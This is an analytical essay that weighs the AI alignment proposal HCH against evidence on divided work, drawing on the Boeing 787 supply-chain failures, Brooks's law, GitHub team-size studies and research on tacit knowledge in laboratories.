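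According to Tang and Zimmerman (2009) in *Managing New Product Development and Supply Chain Risks*, Boeing wanted to cut development time from six years to four and the cost from $10 billion to $6 billion. It also wanted to assemble the finished sections in three days and have partners pay part of the cost. Lab Manager's *A Product Co-Development Cautionary Tale* adds that Japanese airlines were more willing to buy the aircraft because Japanese firms were helping to make it. So Boeing divided the work partly to raise money and win orders, and not only where the design was easiest to separate.

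| | Original plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | Around September 2007 | December 2009 |
| First delivery | May 2008 | September 2011 |
| Deliveries by the end of 2009 | 112 | 0 |

Boeing was slow to see how late the 787 would be. Logistics Manager's *What are the risks* reported that when the delay had reached 10 months, Boeing still planned to deliver 109 aircraft by the end of 2009, only three fewer than it had first planned.

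The cost is harder to determine. *Boeing*, an online repost of a 2011 newspaper report, puts the extra cost at $12 billion to $18 billion, two to three times what Boeing had hoped to spend on development. Its headline attributes the whole sum to outsourcing, but new materials and a strike also delayed the aircraft.

### From missing fasteners to a stalled factory

Boeing's plan for a three-day final assembly depended on sections arriving with their wiring, pipes and insulation already in place. But in 2007 there weren't enough of the special fasteners that hold an airframe together, a risk Boeing had not anticipated, according to Quality Digest. To keep to schedule, partners put in temporary fasteners and shipped sections with much of the work unfinished. When Boeing showed the first 787 to the public on 8 July 2007, it looked complete from outside but lacked most of its systems.

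Workers at the Everett factory, which Boeing had set up to join finished sections, then had to complete the unfinished work. They had to find out what each partner had left undone, replace the temporary fasteners, and install the missing systems. Aircraft makers call this "travelled work", and it usually takes longer than doing the job in the right place. Workers can easily run a bundle of wires through an open section of fuselage, but after the sections are joined they may have to remove other parts to reach the same spot. If a part they need is late, they have to come back when it arrives.

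In October 2007 Boeing announced a delay and blamed parts shortages and work done out of sequence. Design changes also caused problems, since each one could undo recently finished work. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, later described the programme at this stage as a "production paralysis", with Boeing fighting to regain control of its suppliers.

Suppliers were supposed to report their progress through a shared online tool so that Boeing could spot such problems early, but Tang and Zimmerman found that some of the smaller suppliers did not enter accurate or timely information. Boeing and its main partners therefore learned of some delays too late to prevent them.

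An HCH worker who runs out of time might also return an unfinished answer, such as a proof with one step missing. Sending the proof to a fresh copy would take far less work than rewiring an aircraft. But the worker who asked for it has to know that the step is missing, and if other branches have already used the result, someone has to check their answers too.

### Hart-Smith's warning

A Boeing engineer had warned the company about outsourcing three years before the programme began. In *Out-Sourced Profits*, a paper for an internal symposium, Hart-Smith (2001) argued that outsourcing creates work that accountants don't count as part of its cost. A company has to write a more complete specification for an outside supplier than for its own factory, where people can correct omissions as they go. Hart-Smith also asked who would be able to write such specifications if Boeing's staff no longer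 learned by making the parts.

Hart-Smith's main technical worry was that large sections would not fit together. Suppose the edges of two fuselage sections can each be up to 2 mm out of place. Both sections could pass inspection and still be misaligned by 4 mm. If the joint allows only 3 mm, someone has to rework a finished section. He said such mismatches were a major source of unplanned costs.

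Hart-Smith gave an example from the 737. A Boeing plant in Wichita, Kansas, used to make the fuselage in three sections and send them to Seattle by rail, where they never lined up exactly. For later models, Boeing had Wichita complete the whole fuselage and changed the design so that adjustable panels closed the gaps between sections. Hart-Smith thought Boeing was right to change the design along with the division of work, because a design that suits one division may not suit another. A British plant ran into this problem when it decided to assemble the outer part of an Airbus wing before sending it on. The wing was tapered, and the finished outer part would not slide into the inner part.

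Hart-Smith also warned against asking each department or supplier to minimize its own costs. A supplier might save $10,000 by leaving out a bracket that costs $50,000 to add during final assembly. A copy in HCH asked for the cheapest panel could make the same mistake, even with no profit to protect, because the question doesn't include the cost of assembly.

Much of the paper is about profit, so it doesn't bear on HCH. Hart-Smith pointed out that the suppliers of an earlier airliner, the DC-10, made all the profits while the manufacturer, Douglas, paid for the overruns. He predicted that a company in this position would have to help failing suppliers or buy them. Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft division, later called the paper "pretty prescient", according to *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013). Hart-Smith did think outsourcing made sense for engines, and for small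 parts that a specialist could make more precisely, as long as someone planned the whole assembly first.

### The battery fire

On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston's airport, shortly after the passengers and crew left. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan because of a fault in a battery of the same model, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the country's 787s. In *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, traced how Boeing had bought the battery.

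Boeing hired the French firm Thales to design a large part of the electrical system. Thales hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese company, to design and make the battery, and GS Yuasa hired another firm, Kanto, for the unit that monitored it. Boeing's specification, written with help from Thales, set out what the battery had to do and how it would connect to the aircraft.

The checks mostly followed the same chain. Boeing oversaw Thales, and Thales audited GS Yuasa twice before the fire, finding 11 discrepancies, none directly related to how GS Yuasa made the battery or its cells. Boeing first audited GS Yuasa after the fire and found 17 breaches of its requirements there and at Thales. Boeing did have an inspector at GS Yuasa, but the contract limited the inspector to a checklist. Any problem had to go to a Boeing representative in the United States, who would raise it with Thales. When the NTSB's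 investigators visited the factory, they found that welding left debris and that the final inspection could not reliably detect defects that might cause a short circuit.

Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release its contents, about once in 10 million flight hours. Cells vented on two aircraft within 52,000 flight hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such incidents in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

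Boeing also wrongly assumed that a short circuit would affect only one cell and would not start a fire. In Boston, the heat spread from one cell to the other seven. GS Yuasa had tested for this, but it used a battery that differed from the final design and did not test the most severe conditions possible in service. An HCH worker could just as easily receive the answer "the test found no spread" without learning how hot the battery was during the test.

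But the fire is weaker evidence against dividing work than the chain of contracts suggests. The NTSB mainly blamed Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. Boeing also had earlier signs of trouble. A development battery caught fire at a supplier in 2006, and in 2009 a cell overheated and vented in a test, which Boeing and its suppliers traced to a probable short circuit. They changed the design both times, but Boeing kept its assumption. So some of the important information reached the top, where people drew the wrong conclusion from it. The NTSB also notes that outsourcing can work well when someone verifies every stage of design and manufacture.

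### How Boeing regained control

*Managing a Global Partnership Model* (Kotha and Srikanth, 2013) studies how Boeing dealt with the problems. Boeing brought some of the people together in one place, set up a central support centre, took back some of the suppliers' work, and used its bargaining power to make partners change. The paper argues that these measures were meant to let Boeing see what was happening across the partner firms and who knew what, and to give the partners reasons to make this easier to see.

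The support centre opened in December 2008 above the assembly line in Everett. *Boeing's integration center helps keep the Dreamliner on track* (Dunlop, 2009) describes a control room where staff tracked the production of several hundred thousand parts around the clock. They monitored suppliers at every level, including those that had no contract with Boeing. FlightGlobal later reported that travelled work was declining.

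Boeing also bought some of the operations where work was going wrong. It acquired Vought's half of Global Aeronautica in 2008, Vought's rear-fuselage plant in South Carolina in 2009, and then Alenia's half of the venture. SupplyChainBrain reported that Albaugh called joining the fuselage critical to the programme's success. In December 2025 Boeing bought Spirit AeroSystems, the former Wichita plant it had sold in 2005, which made the front of the 787's fuselage and fuselages for the 737. Zonebourse's *L'addition s'allonge pour Boeing après le rachat de Spirit AeroSystems* (2026) puts the price at about $8.4 billion and says Boeing has since raised its estimate of the liabilities on some of Spirit's contracts by $455 million.

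Owning a supplier doesn't guarantee that its parts will fit. Boeing stopped delivering the 787 in 2020 because of manufacturing defects, including tiny gaps where fuselage sections met, even though it had owned the South Carolina plants for a decade. Xataka's *Boeing necesita que el 787 Dreamliner funcione como un reloj*, citing a US government inspector, reports delays of almost two years and more than $5.8 billion in rework for Boeing and its suppliers. At Spirit, defects started to fall before Boeing bought the company. Ryan's *Boeing Reports Supply Chain Quality Improvements* cites a Boeing executive who said they had dropped by about 60% since Boeing added inspections. Much of that period came before the sale, so closer inspection may have mattered more than ownership.

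### How much of this would happen in HCH?

The 787 was a poor test of dividing work, because Boeing changed so much at once. Few firms had made such large composite structures before, and many suppliers were making their parts for the first time. Tang said in SupplyChainBrain's *Building Boeing's Dreamliner* that Boeing had copied the layered structure of Toyota's supply chain, which Toyota had taken 50 years to perfect. A strike by Boeing's machinists also stopped work for about eight weeks in 2008.

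Some of the trouble came from conflicting interests. Tang and Zimmerman note that the main partners would not recover their development costs until Boeing delivered the aircraft. A partner who paid for overtime to finish early would gain nothing if another was still late, so each had a reason to go slowly. Copies of one person with a shared goal would not have this conflict or any reason to hide a delay.

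Other companies have divided aircraft work among suppliers more successfully. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared programmes at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, whose results ranged from very successful to severely delayed. The 787 also recovered. Boeing delivered 88 of them in 2025, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing hopes to max out 737 and 787 capacity* (2026). In September 2026 it said that production was stable at eight a month and should reach ten in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026). Dividing the work this way was possible, but it took far more time and supervision than Boeing had planned.

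HCH is most likely to repeat the failures that even honest, hard-working partners could have caused. Two workers can each meet their specification and still produce parts that don't fit together. A worker can leave out the conditions of a test because nobody asked for them, or put off a job without knowing that the next step will make it much harder. A shared goal wouldn't prevent these failures, because each worker still wouldn't know what the others needed.

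HCH could copy part of Boeing's remedy by having more workers check each answer. But Boeing also needed people who could examine the suppliers below its direct partners, and who stayed long enough to learn where problems usually arose. Strict HCH rules out both. In strong HCH, a worker could follow references down to a small supplier's battery test, but would have 15 minutes to work out which of several hundred thousand parts to ask about.

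## Why can adding people make a late project later?

"Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," Fred Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He named this Brooks's law and admitted that it was an outrageous oversimplification. He had come to distrust adding people, an obvious remedy for lateness, while managing OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than 1,000 people worked on OS/360 at its peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

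Ideal HCH has no deadline, but it takes on harder questions by adding workers, so we need to know which of the problems behind Brooks's law would also arise in HCH.

### Training, dividing again and talking

Managers often measure a job in person-months, as if people and months were interchangeable. Brooks thought they were interchangeable only for work like picking cotton, which people can divide up and do without talking to each other. A pregnancy can't be divided, so adding people doesn't shorten it. Most software falls in between, because people can divide the work but have to coordinate, and adding people to such a project creates three kinds of extra work.

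Adding people can delay a late project because the newcomers need training. Each of them has to learn the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work, so the amount of training grows in proportion to their number, and experienced people have to stop work to teach them. Someone also has to divide the work again. If a job was split into three parts and now has to be split into five, the new parts won't match the old ones, so the team loses some finished work and has to test the whole system for longer. Finally, a larger team spends more time on communication.

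Brooks gives the example of a job estimated at 12 person-months and assigned to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone after two months instead of one. If only that part of the estimate was wrong, 9 person-months of work remain and two months are left. Finishing on time would take 4½ people, so the manager adds two. But one of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress. At the end of that month, at least 7 person-months of work remain, and five people cannot do that in the one month left.

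The example shows that newcomers may not save the deadline, but it doesn't show that they make the project later. Counting only the cost of training, the team would finish as follows:

| People added after month 2 | Work left after month 3 | Team size | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 person-months | 3 | Month 5 |
| 2 | 7 person-months | 5 | Month 4.4 |
| 4 | 7 person-months | 7 | Month 4 |

Adding two people still saves more than half a month. Dividing the work again and communicating would have to take another 3 person-months to cancel this gain. Brooks thought the product would end up about as late as if nobody had been added, but he did not measure this extra work.

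Brooks's law looks even weaker if the whole estimate was too low. Then 18 person-months of work remain after month 2, and the original three people would finish at the end of month 8. Suppose the manager adds six people, and the original three spend a month training them. The nine people then have 18 person-months of work left and finish at the end of month 5. Adding people would make the project later only if it took up more than 27 person-months in other ways, which is more than all the remaining work.

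Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, who built computer simulations of software projects, qualified the law in a similar way. They concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. This result depends on their assumptions about training and communication, so it helps clarify the law more than it tests it.

The speed of hiring probably matters too. Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories estimated that a large project can grow by 30% a year before the strain damages its informal lines of communication (Brooks's notes, in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*). The manager in the example increases the team by 67% at once.

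HCH would avoid some of this extra work. Its workers don't stop to train one another, and nobody has to persuade an existing team to accept a new division of work. But every worker needs enough background to answer their question. If each worker spends 5 of their 15 minutes reading it, that uses a third of all the labour in the tree. By comparison, an employee who trains for a month and stays for two years spends only about 4% of that time on training.

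### How many conversations?

If everyone in a group of n people has to work with everyone else, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of people have to coordinate. Each person has n − 1 colleagues, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. A tree needs only n − 1 links, because everyone except the person at the top has one link to the person above.

| People | Pairs | Links in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
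| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |
| 10,101 | 51,010,050 | 10,100 |

The last row is for a group the size of Ought's tree with two levels of delegation. No organisation could hold 51 million separate conversations about one problem. HCH keeps communication manageable by letting workers communicate only along the links in a tree, so no worker has to deal with more than 101 others.

The drawback is that workers in different branches can't settle anything directly. Brooks describes a programmer who runs into trouble with one function and makes it slower, because statistics show that other programs will rarely need it. Meanwhile, a colleague is designing a major part of the system that needs the function to be fast. Both decisions are reasonable, and a phone call would reveal the conflict. In strict HCH, only a worker above both branches could notice it, and only if every answer on the way up included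 the change.

In a tree of 10,101 workers, two workers chosen at random from the 10,000 at the lowest level have a 99% chance of being in different main branches, with only the top worker above them both. If 1,000 such pairs each had a matter to settle, about 990 of the matters would need the top worker's attention. With 15 minutes for all of them, the top worker would have less than one second for each.

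Brooks thought that a tree suits authority, since nobody can answer to two bosses, but is a "barely passable approximation" to how people need to communicate. He saw committees and task forces as ways to make up for this. On OS/360 he encouraged phone calls and regular meetings, and gave every programmer a workbook containing all the project's documents. Within six months the workbook was about five feet thick, and programmers received about 150 pages of changes a day, which would take five hours to read at two minutes a page.

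Strong HCH could keep such a workbook in its shared memory, but a worker would have time to read only seven or eight of those pages. Parnas's alternative was to hide each module's details from other programmers. Brooks objected that this relies on someone defining every interface perfectly, but twenty years later, in a new edition of the book, he wrote that Parnas had been right.

### Do larger teams produce less?

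Researchers have looked for the effects of team size in the records of GitHub, a website where programmers share code and save changes in batches called commits. Their results conflict. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that large teams produced more per person, although the effect was weaker in the largest groups. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, found the opposite, and so did Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*

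| Study | Projects | Output | Period | Total output if the team doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 164 | Commits | 5 days | × 2.5 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 58 | Characters changed | 7 days | × 1.1 |
| Gote and colleagues | 201 | Several measures of code changed | 42 weeks | × 1.4 to 1.6 |

The figures for the last two studies come from their findings on output per person. In Scholtes and colleagues' data, output per member varies with team size to the power of −0.86. Doubling the team therefore multiplies output per member by 2^−0.86, or 0.55, and total output by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1. But they counted anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days as a member, and many of these people did nothing in a given week. Among members who were active that week, doubling the team reduced output per person by only about 22%.

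Gote and colleagues sampled teams of 2 to 1,711 people and tried to include similar numbers of projects at each size. They found that doubling a team reduced output per person by 22% to 30%, holding constant how many colleagues' code each person edited and what share of their edits were to other people's code. Output was also lower where that share was higher. Before they controlled for these two factors, two of their eight measures suggested a best team size, of 7 or 19 people, but they warned against taking either number literally.

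In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), Maillart and Sornette replied that the disagreement came from the choice of projects. Most of theirs had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had chosen larger ones. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by applying each team's method to the other's projects. With Sornette's method, output more than doubled when team size doubled in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, output less than doubled in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the choice of projects.

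Gut and Goldman identified a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues appeared to have left out statistically weak results, which removed many cases where team size made little difference. Scholtes and colleagues included the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload a lot of code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look very productive. The two methods still gave different results after Gut and Goldman corrected for both biases. Larger teams produced more per person in about 85% of projects by Sornette's method and in about 37% by Scholtes's.

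The highest estimate is also doubtful because Sornette and colleagues counted active people and measured output over the same five days. Just before a release, more people may join in and each may work harder, so output per person would rise with the number of people even if they didn't help one another.

The software researchers use to collect data can also affect the result. In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies of software development, using four different programs to extract the records. The main conclusions of two studies held up, but those of the third depended on which program they used.

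The GitHub studies don't test Brooks's law directly, because they measure how much code people changed, not whether newcomers delayed a late project. Research on commercial software comes a little closer to testing it. Scholtes and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Comstock and colleagues looked at more than 4,000 industrial projects and concluded that doubling the team does not halve the time. But doubling the team could still make a project finish sooner. For example, a project that would take ten months with five people and seven months with ten is consistent with this finding.

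All three estimates in the table are above 1, so larger teams produced more in total even where each person produced less. This is encouraging for HCH, because its ideal form has unlimited workers and doesn't need each one to be efficient. But the amount of code is a poor measure of whether a group has solved a hard problem, since a thousand people can write more code than ten and still produce a worse program.

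### Conceptual integrity

Brooks thought the most important quality of a design was conceptual integrity, meaning that it seems to be the work of one mind. Suppose one worker designs the delete command for documents and another designs it for photographs. The first command moves documents to a bin, and the second erases photographs immediately. Both choices are sensible, and both commands pass their tests. But someone who has learned to rely on the bin will eventually lose a photograph. Brooks would leave out a good feature if it did not fit the rest of the design.

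Brooks learned this from what he called a multimillion-dollar mistake. The manager of architecture on OS/360 had 10 good people who could write the system's specifications in ten months, three months more than the schedule allowed. Another manager offered to do it on time with 150 people, who would otherwise have had nothing to do. Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, so 15 times as many people took the same ten months the architects had asked for. The specifications were also much worse, and Brooks estimated that their lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's judgement of one decision, and we can't know whether the 10 architects would have kept to their own estimate.

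Brooks still thought that large systems needed many people. He calculated that 10 excellent programmers would need about 10 years to write OS/360, even if they were seven times as productive as mediocre ones and having less to communicate made them another seven times as productive. He wanted a few people to decide how the system would look to its users and many others to build it. The architect of a clock, for example, designs the face, the hands and the winding knob, and leaves the mechanism to someone else.

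To build the software, Brooks favoured a proposal by Harlan Mills, also of IBM, to organise programmers like a surgical team. A chief programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes the program. A "copilot" knows all of the code and discusses the design, but the surgeon makes the decisions. Eight others support them, including a tester, a toolsmith and an expert on the programming language. If 200 people work in such teams of ten, only the 20 surgeons have to agree on the design.

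The evidence for this arrangement is limited. Brooks cites one small trial, which went extremely well. In a study described by Gut and Goldman, Murić and colleagues found that teams on GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors were more productive when a few people did most of the work. But that could also happen because very productive people end up doing most of the work.

HCH could supply the surgeon with excellent assistants. A worker can look for errors in one function, or find the neatest way to write an instruction, without knowing the whole program. But the surgeon must know the whole program, and no HCH worker has time to learn it. Suppose a design has 100 components, each with a one-page description. At two minutes a page, reading them once takes more than three hours, and an HCH worker has 15 minutes. The worker could read a short summary instead, but whoever wrote it would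 have to know which details mattered to the rest of the design, and would also have only 15 minutes.

A small set of principles would be easier to share. The top worker could decide that every delete command uses a bin and attach this rule to each question, or all the copies could follow a protocol prepared in advance. Either approach works for choices that someone foresees. Brooks's System/360 architects also faced choices that nobody had foreseen, and they met builders and users for half a day every week to settle them. Brooks thought these meetings worked partly because the same people came for months and nobody had to bring them up to date.

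### Would copies need less explanation?

Proponents of HCH can reply that these problems are worse for strangers than for copies. Brooks allowed that a design could come from "a very small number of agreeing resonant minds", and copies of one person would agree more readily than any other minds. They would use words in the same way and have the same taste. If the person thinks that deleting a file should always be reversible, both workers may decide, without discussing it, to send deleted files to a recycle bin.

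This reply weakens the comparison with OS/360, whose programmers had different habits and different managers to please. But copies with the same judgement can still reach incompatible decisions when they know different things. In the earlier example, one programmer had seen statistics that made a slow function look harmless, and the other had a design that needed it to be fast. Two copies in their places would probably have made the same mistake.

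Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has described engineering teams whose members needed heavily overlapping knowledge. This is one person's testimony, but it fits Colfer and Baldwin's finding that firms did well when they divided the tasks but knew more than their own part required. How much it counts against HCH depends on which knowledge has to overlap. Copies of an experienced engineer would all understand motors and batteries equally well, but they would not all know that this motor runs hot, or that someone rejected a larger battery last week because it would not fit.

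Many programmers have opened a file they wrote a year earlier and been unable to tell why they wrote it that way, even though the author had the same training and habits of thought. They may work it out faster than a stranger would, but a worker in HCH would have to work out the reasons behind every piece of work they took over.

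## How much of a scientist's skill can be written down?

HCH workers share what they learn by writing it down, so the tree can use only the knowledge they put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that people know more than they can tell. You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but you probably couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. He called this tacit knowledge and thought science depends on it. If he was right, scientific papers leave out part of what made the work possible, and HCH workers' answers might do the same.

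### Copying a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories by studying how physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser. Gas lasers can be more powerful at higher pressure, but electricity then tends to jump through the gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which worked at atmospheric pressure by using pulses of electricity too short for an arc to form. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

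In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five were university departments. He interviewed physicists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the design to Britain.

Most of the British physicists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970. A more detailed journal article followed in June, and some unpublished reports also circulated. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never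 built one, and both failed.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the visitors learned. In a working laboratory, they would see a metal frame holding a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, close to the top electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the wire to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the wire's length mattered.

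Even the experts didn't always know what mattered in building a laser. One laboratory sent out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow these instructions found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly into shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

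Scientists left out some information on purpose, though. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you did something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. The British universities were competing, and some physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. Copies with a shared goal would have no reason to withhold information. But secrecy can't explain every failure, because visitors also missed crucial details in laboratories that hid nothing.

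### Measuring sapphire

Collins found a similar case among physicists choosing a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The mirrors need a high quality factor (Q), meaning that their vibrations die away slowly. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, its vibration halves in size after about 0.22 × Q/f seconds. At 40,000 vibrations a second, this takes 37 minutes if Q is 400 million, but less than 5 minutes if Q is 50 million.

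A group in Moscow had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. As Collins recounts in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), for about 20 years nobody in the West measured more than about 50 million. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still didn't get a high value. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week, including 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian help.

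The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, which must absorb as little energy as possible. The Moscow group's book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, but the right amount was hard to describe. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. He also used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group, and saved time by pumping less air out of the chamber for trial runs. Above all, he was patient and would keep making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow group had been tempted to accept a value after a morning of similar results.

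Most of this is easy to write down once someone knows that it matters. "Use a short thread" is a clear instruction, and the Russian book had a diagram of one, though readers could assume that it wasn't to scale. Collins suggests that papers should report how hard a result was to obtain, for example that it took 165 attempts at first and now takes about seven. HCH workers could add a line like this to their answers to help others decide whether to keep trying. Personal contact may not have been essential, since an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian results independently.

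### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational knowledge, which people could put into words but haven't; somatic knowledge, which is a skill of the body; and collective knowledge, which belongs to a community.

The length of the laser's wire is an example of relational knowledge. People leave such things unsaid because they want to keep a secret, have too little space, or don't realise that the other person needs to be told. A written subquestion or answer could convey this knowledge, but only if the writer knew what to include. Collins uses the term "mismatched salience" for cases where the expert doesn't realise that something needs saying and the learner doesn't know what to ask.

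Riding a bicycle is the usual example of somatic knowledge. Someone can write down the physics of balance, but reading it won't teach you to ride. Judging the right amount of grease may be partly somatic too. One of the physicists told Collins that he could "sort of tell" from the band of grease left on the crystal.

Collective knowledge includes knowing how to use a language, which changes as its speakers change. Taber, who reviewed the book, explains that Collins sees individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society. In his laser study, Collins argued that even algebra depends on rules that nobody states, such as that x means the same thing in chalk as in print. A subquestion could not list all of these rules, but every copy would already know them. A tree would have more difficulty developing a new branch of mathematics. A community of mathematicians would gradually agree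 on what the new terms meant and which arguments were acceptable, but each new copy would know only the conventions that existed when the person was copied.

### Repeating cancer experiments

Collins's evidence comes from a few laboratories, and he admits that the TEA laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology provides a larger sample. From 2013 to 2020, its researchers tried to repeat experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. They chose 193 experiments and tried to write complete instructions for each one from the paper and its supplementary files. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, report how much they had to ask the original authors:

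| Clarification needed | Experiments |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A little | 17 |
| Some | 77 |
| Moderate | 60 |
| Strong | 29 |
| Extreme | 10 |

Researchers trying to repeat published experiments could not write complete instructions for any of them from the published material alone. In one of the worst cases, the paper didn't say how many cells to inject into each mouse or exactly when to take the measurements. The original researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or didn't reply.

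Most of the missing details the researchers describe were ordinary facts, such as quantities, dates and catalogue numbers. Journals limit the length of papers, and scientists gain little from describing their methods fully. These results therefore show how much scientists leave out, not how much they couldn't write down. HCH workers would have different incentives, but even less time to write.

The next stage, running the experiments, gives better evidence about the limits of written instructions. The researchers wrote full instructions for 87 experiments, and other scientists reviewed them before the work began. The laboratories started 76 of the experiments and still had to change the instructions for 51 (67%). In one case, at least 80% of the cells had to express a particular gene before the experiment could continue. The laboratory never reached that level, even with new cells and suggestions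 from the scientists who ran the original experiment. The project completed only 50 of its 193 planned experiments, partly because of rising costs and difficulty in getting materials.

The original findings may also have been wrong. In *What have we learned?*, an editorial in the journal that published the project's results, Rodgers and Collings (2021) concluded that this kind of cancer research is less reproducible than it should be. If the cells never behaved as a paper claimed, more detail about the method would not have helped. Errington and colleagues add that the new laboratories may have made unnoticed mistakes, or that the result may have depended on something nobody had identified. Only an unidentified factor like this, or a step accidentally left out of the instructions, would be an example of missing know-how.

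### When a leading scientist dies

If published papers contained everything that a scientist's colleagues needed, those colleagues should lose less when the scientist dies. How much scientists help one another is hard to measure, because successful people tend to choose successful collaborators. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) avoided much of this problem by studying 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' coauthors at medical schools, and compared nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthor had not died. The two groups had matching career lengths and trends in output before the death.

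After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%, with papers in frequently cited journals counted more heavily. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%. The decline became clear after three or four years and did not reverse.

Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations. If the coauthors had mainly lost someone with skills their current projects needed, recent and close collaborators should have suffered most, but the differences were small and statistically insignificant. On average, the last joint paper was already nine years old. Coauthors did not suffer more if the star had sat on panels that awarded grants, which counts against the idea that they had mainly lost a useful connection. Any effect of grief would probably have faded over time. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out some kinds of influence, such as a star's influence over journal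 editors.

The topic of a coauthor's research mattered more. The study's estimates imply that output fell by about 17% among the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% among the rest, although this difference was only just statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas.

It doesn't follow that the stars' papers left out important knowledge, because even a perfect record of a scientist's past work would not contain the ideas they would have had later. Coauthors at the star's own institution suffered no more than those elsewhere, which suggests that hands-on demonstrations were not especially important. This evidence is weak, since institutions may have compensated local coauthors for the loss in other ways.

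HCH also would not lose its expert as these coauthors did, because a worker could always consult another copy. If the person copied is a leading cancer researcher, every copy has that researcher's taste in problems and can suggest new ideas. But HCH would lose whatever each worker had learned since being copied and had not written down.

### What copies would still have to write

Much of the evidence from laboratories applies only partly to HCH. Workers in HCH answer questions and don't have to grease a thread or inject a mouse. They also share all the tacit skill of the person who was copied, including expertise that took years to acquire. They would still have to write down anything useful they learned during the task.

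Suppose a worker has to prove that a quantity is always less than 1. They find a promising method that works except when two of the numbers are almost equal, run out of time, and answer, "I couldn't prove it." The next copy has the same training, so they may well try the same method and get stuck at the same point. One more sentence describing the exception would have prevented this, but the first worker doesn't know how others will use the answer and may not realise that the exception is worth mentioning.

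Copies should still need less explanation from each other than strangers do, since the writer can leave out anything they both knew when they were copied. The leader of the Glasgow group said that he and Checkhov thought the same way and hardly needed to exchange words. But they worked side by side at the same machine, whereas HCH workers can't watch one another.

The failures of Collins's go-betweens may be more worrying for strict HCH. A worker who relays an answer between branches can repeat it word for word, but hasn't done the work behind it, so can't say what the writer tried first or which step was delicate. The cancer researchers could ask the original authors, who sometimes remembered the missing details or had records of them, but a worker in strict HCH would have nobody to ask.

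Strong HCH would help here if follow-up questions went to a helper who still remembered the work. In Ought's version for real people, those questions go to someone new, so anything missing from the written record would still be lost.

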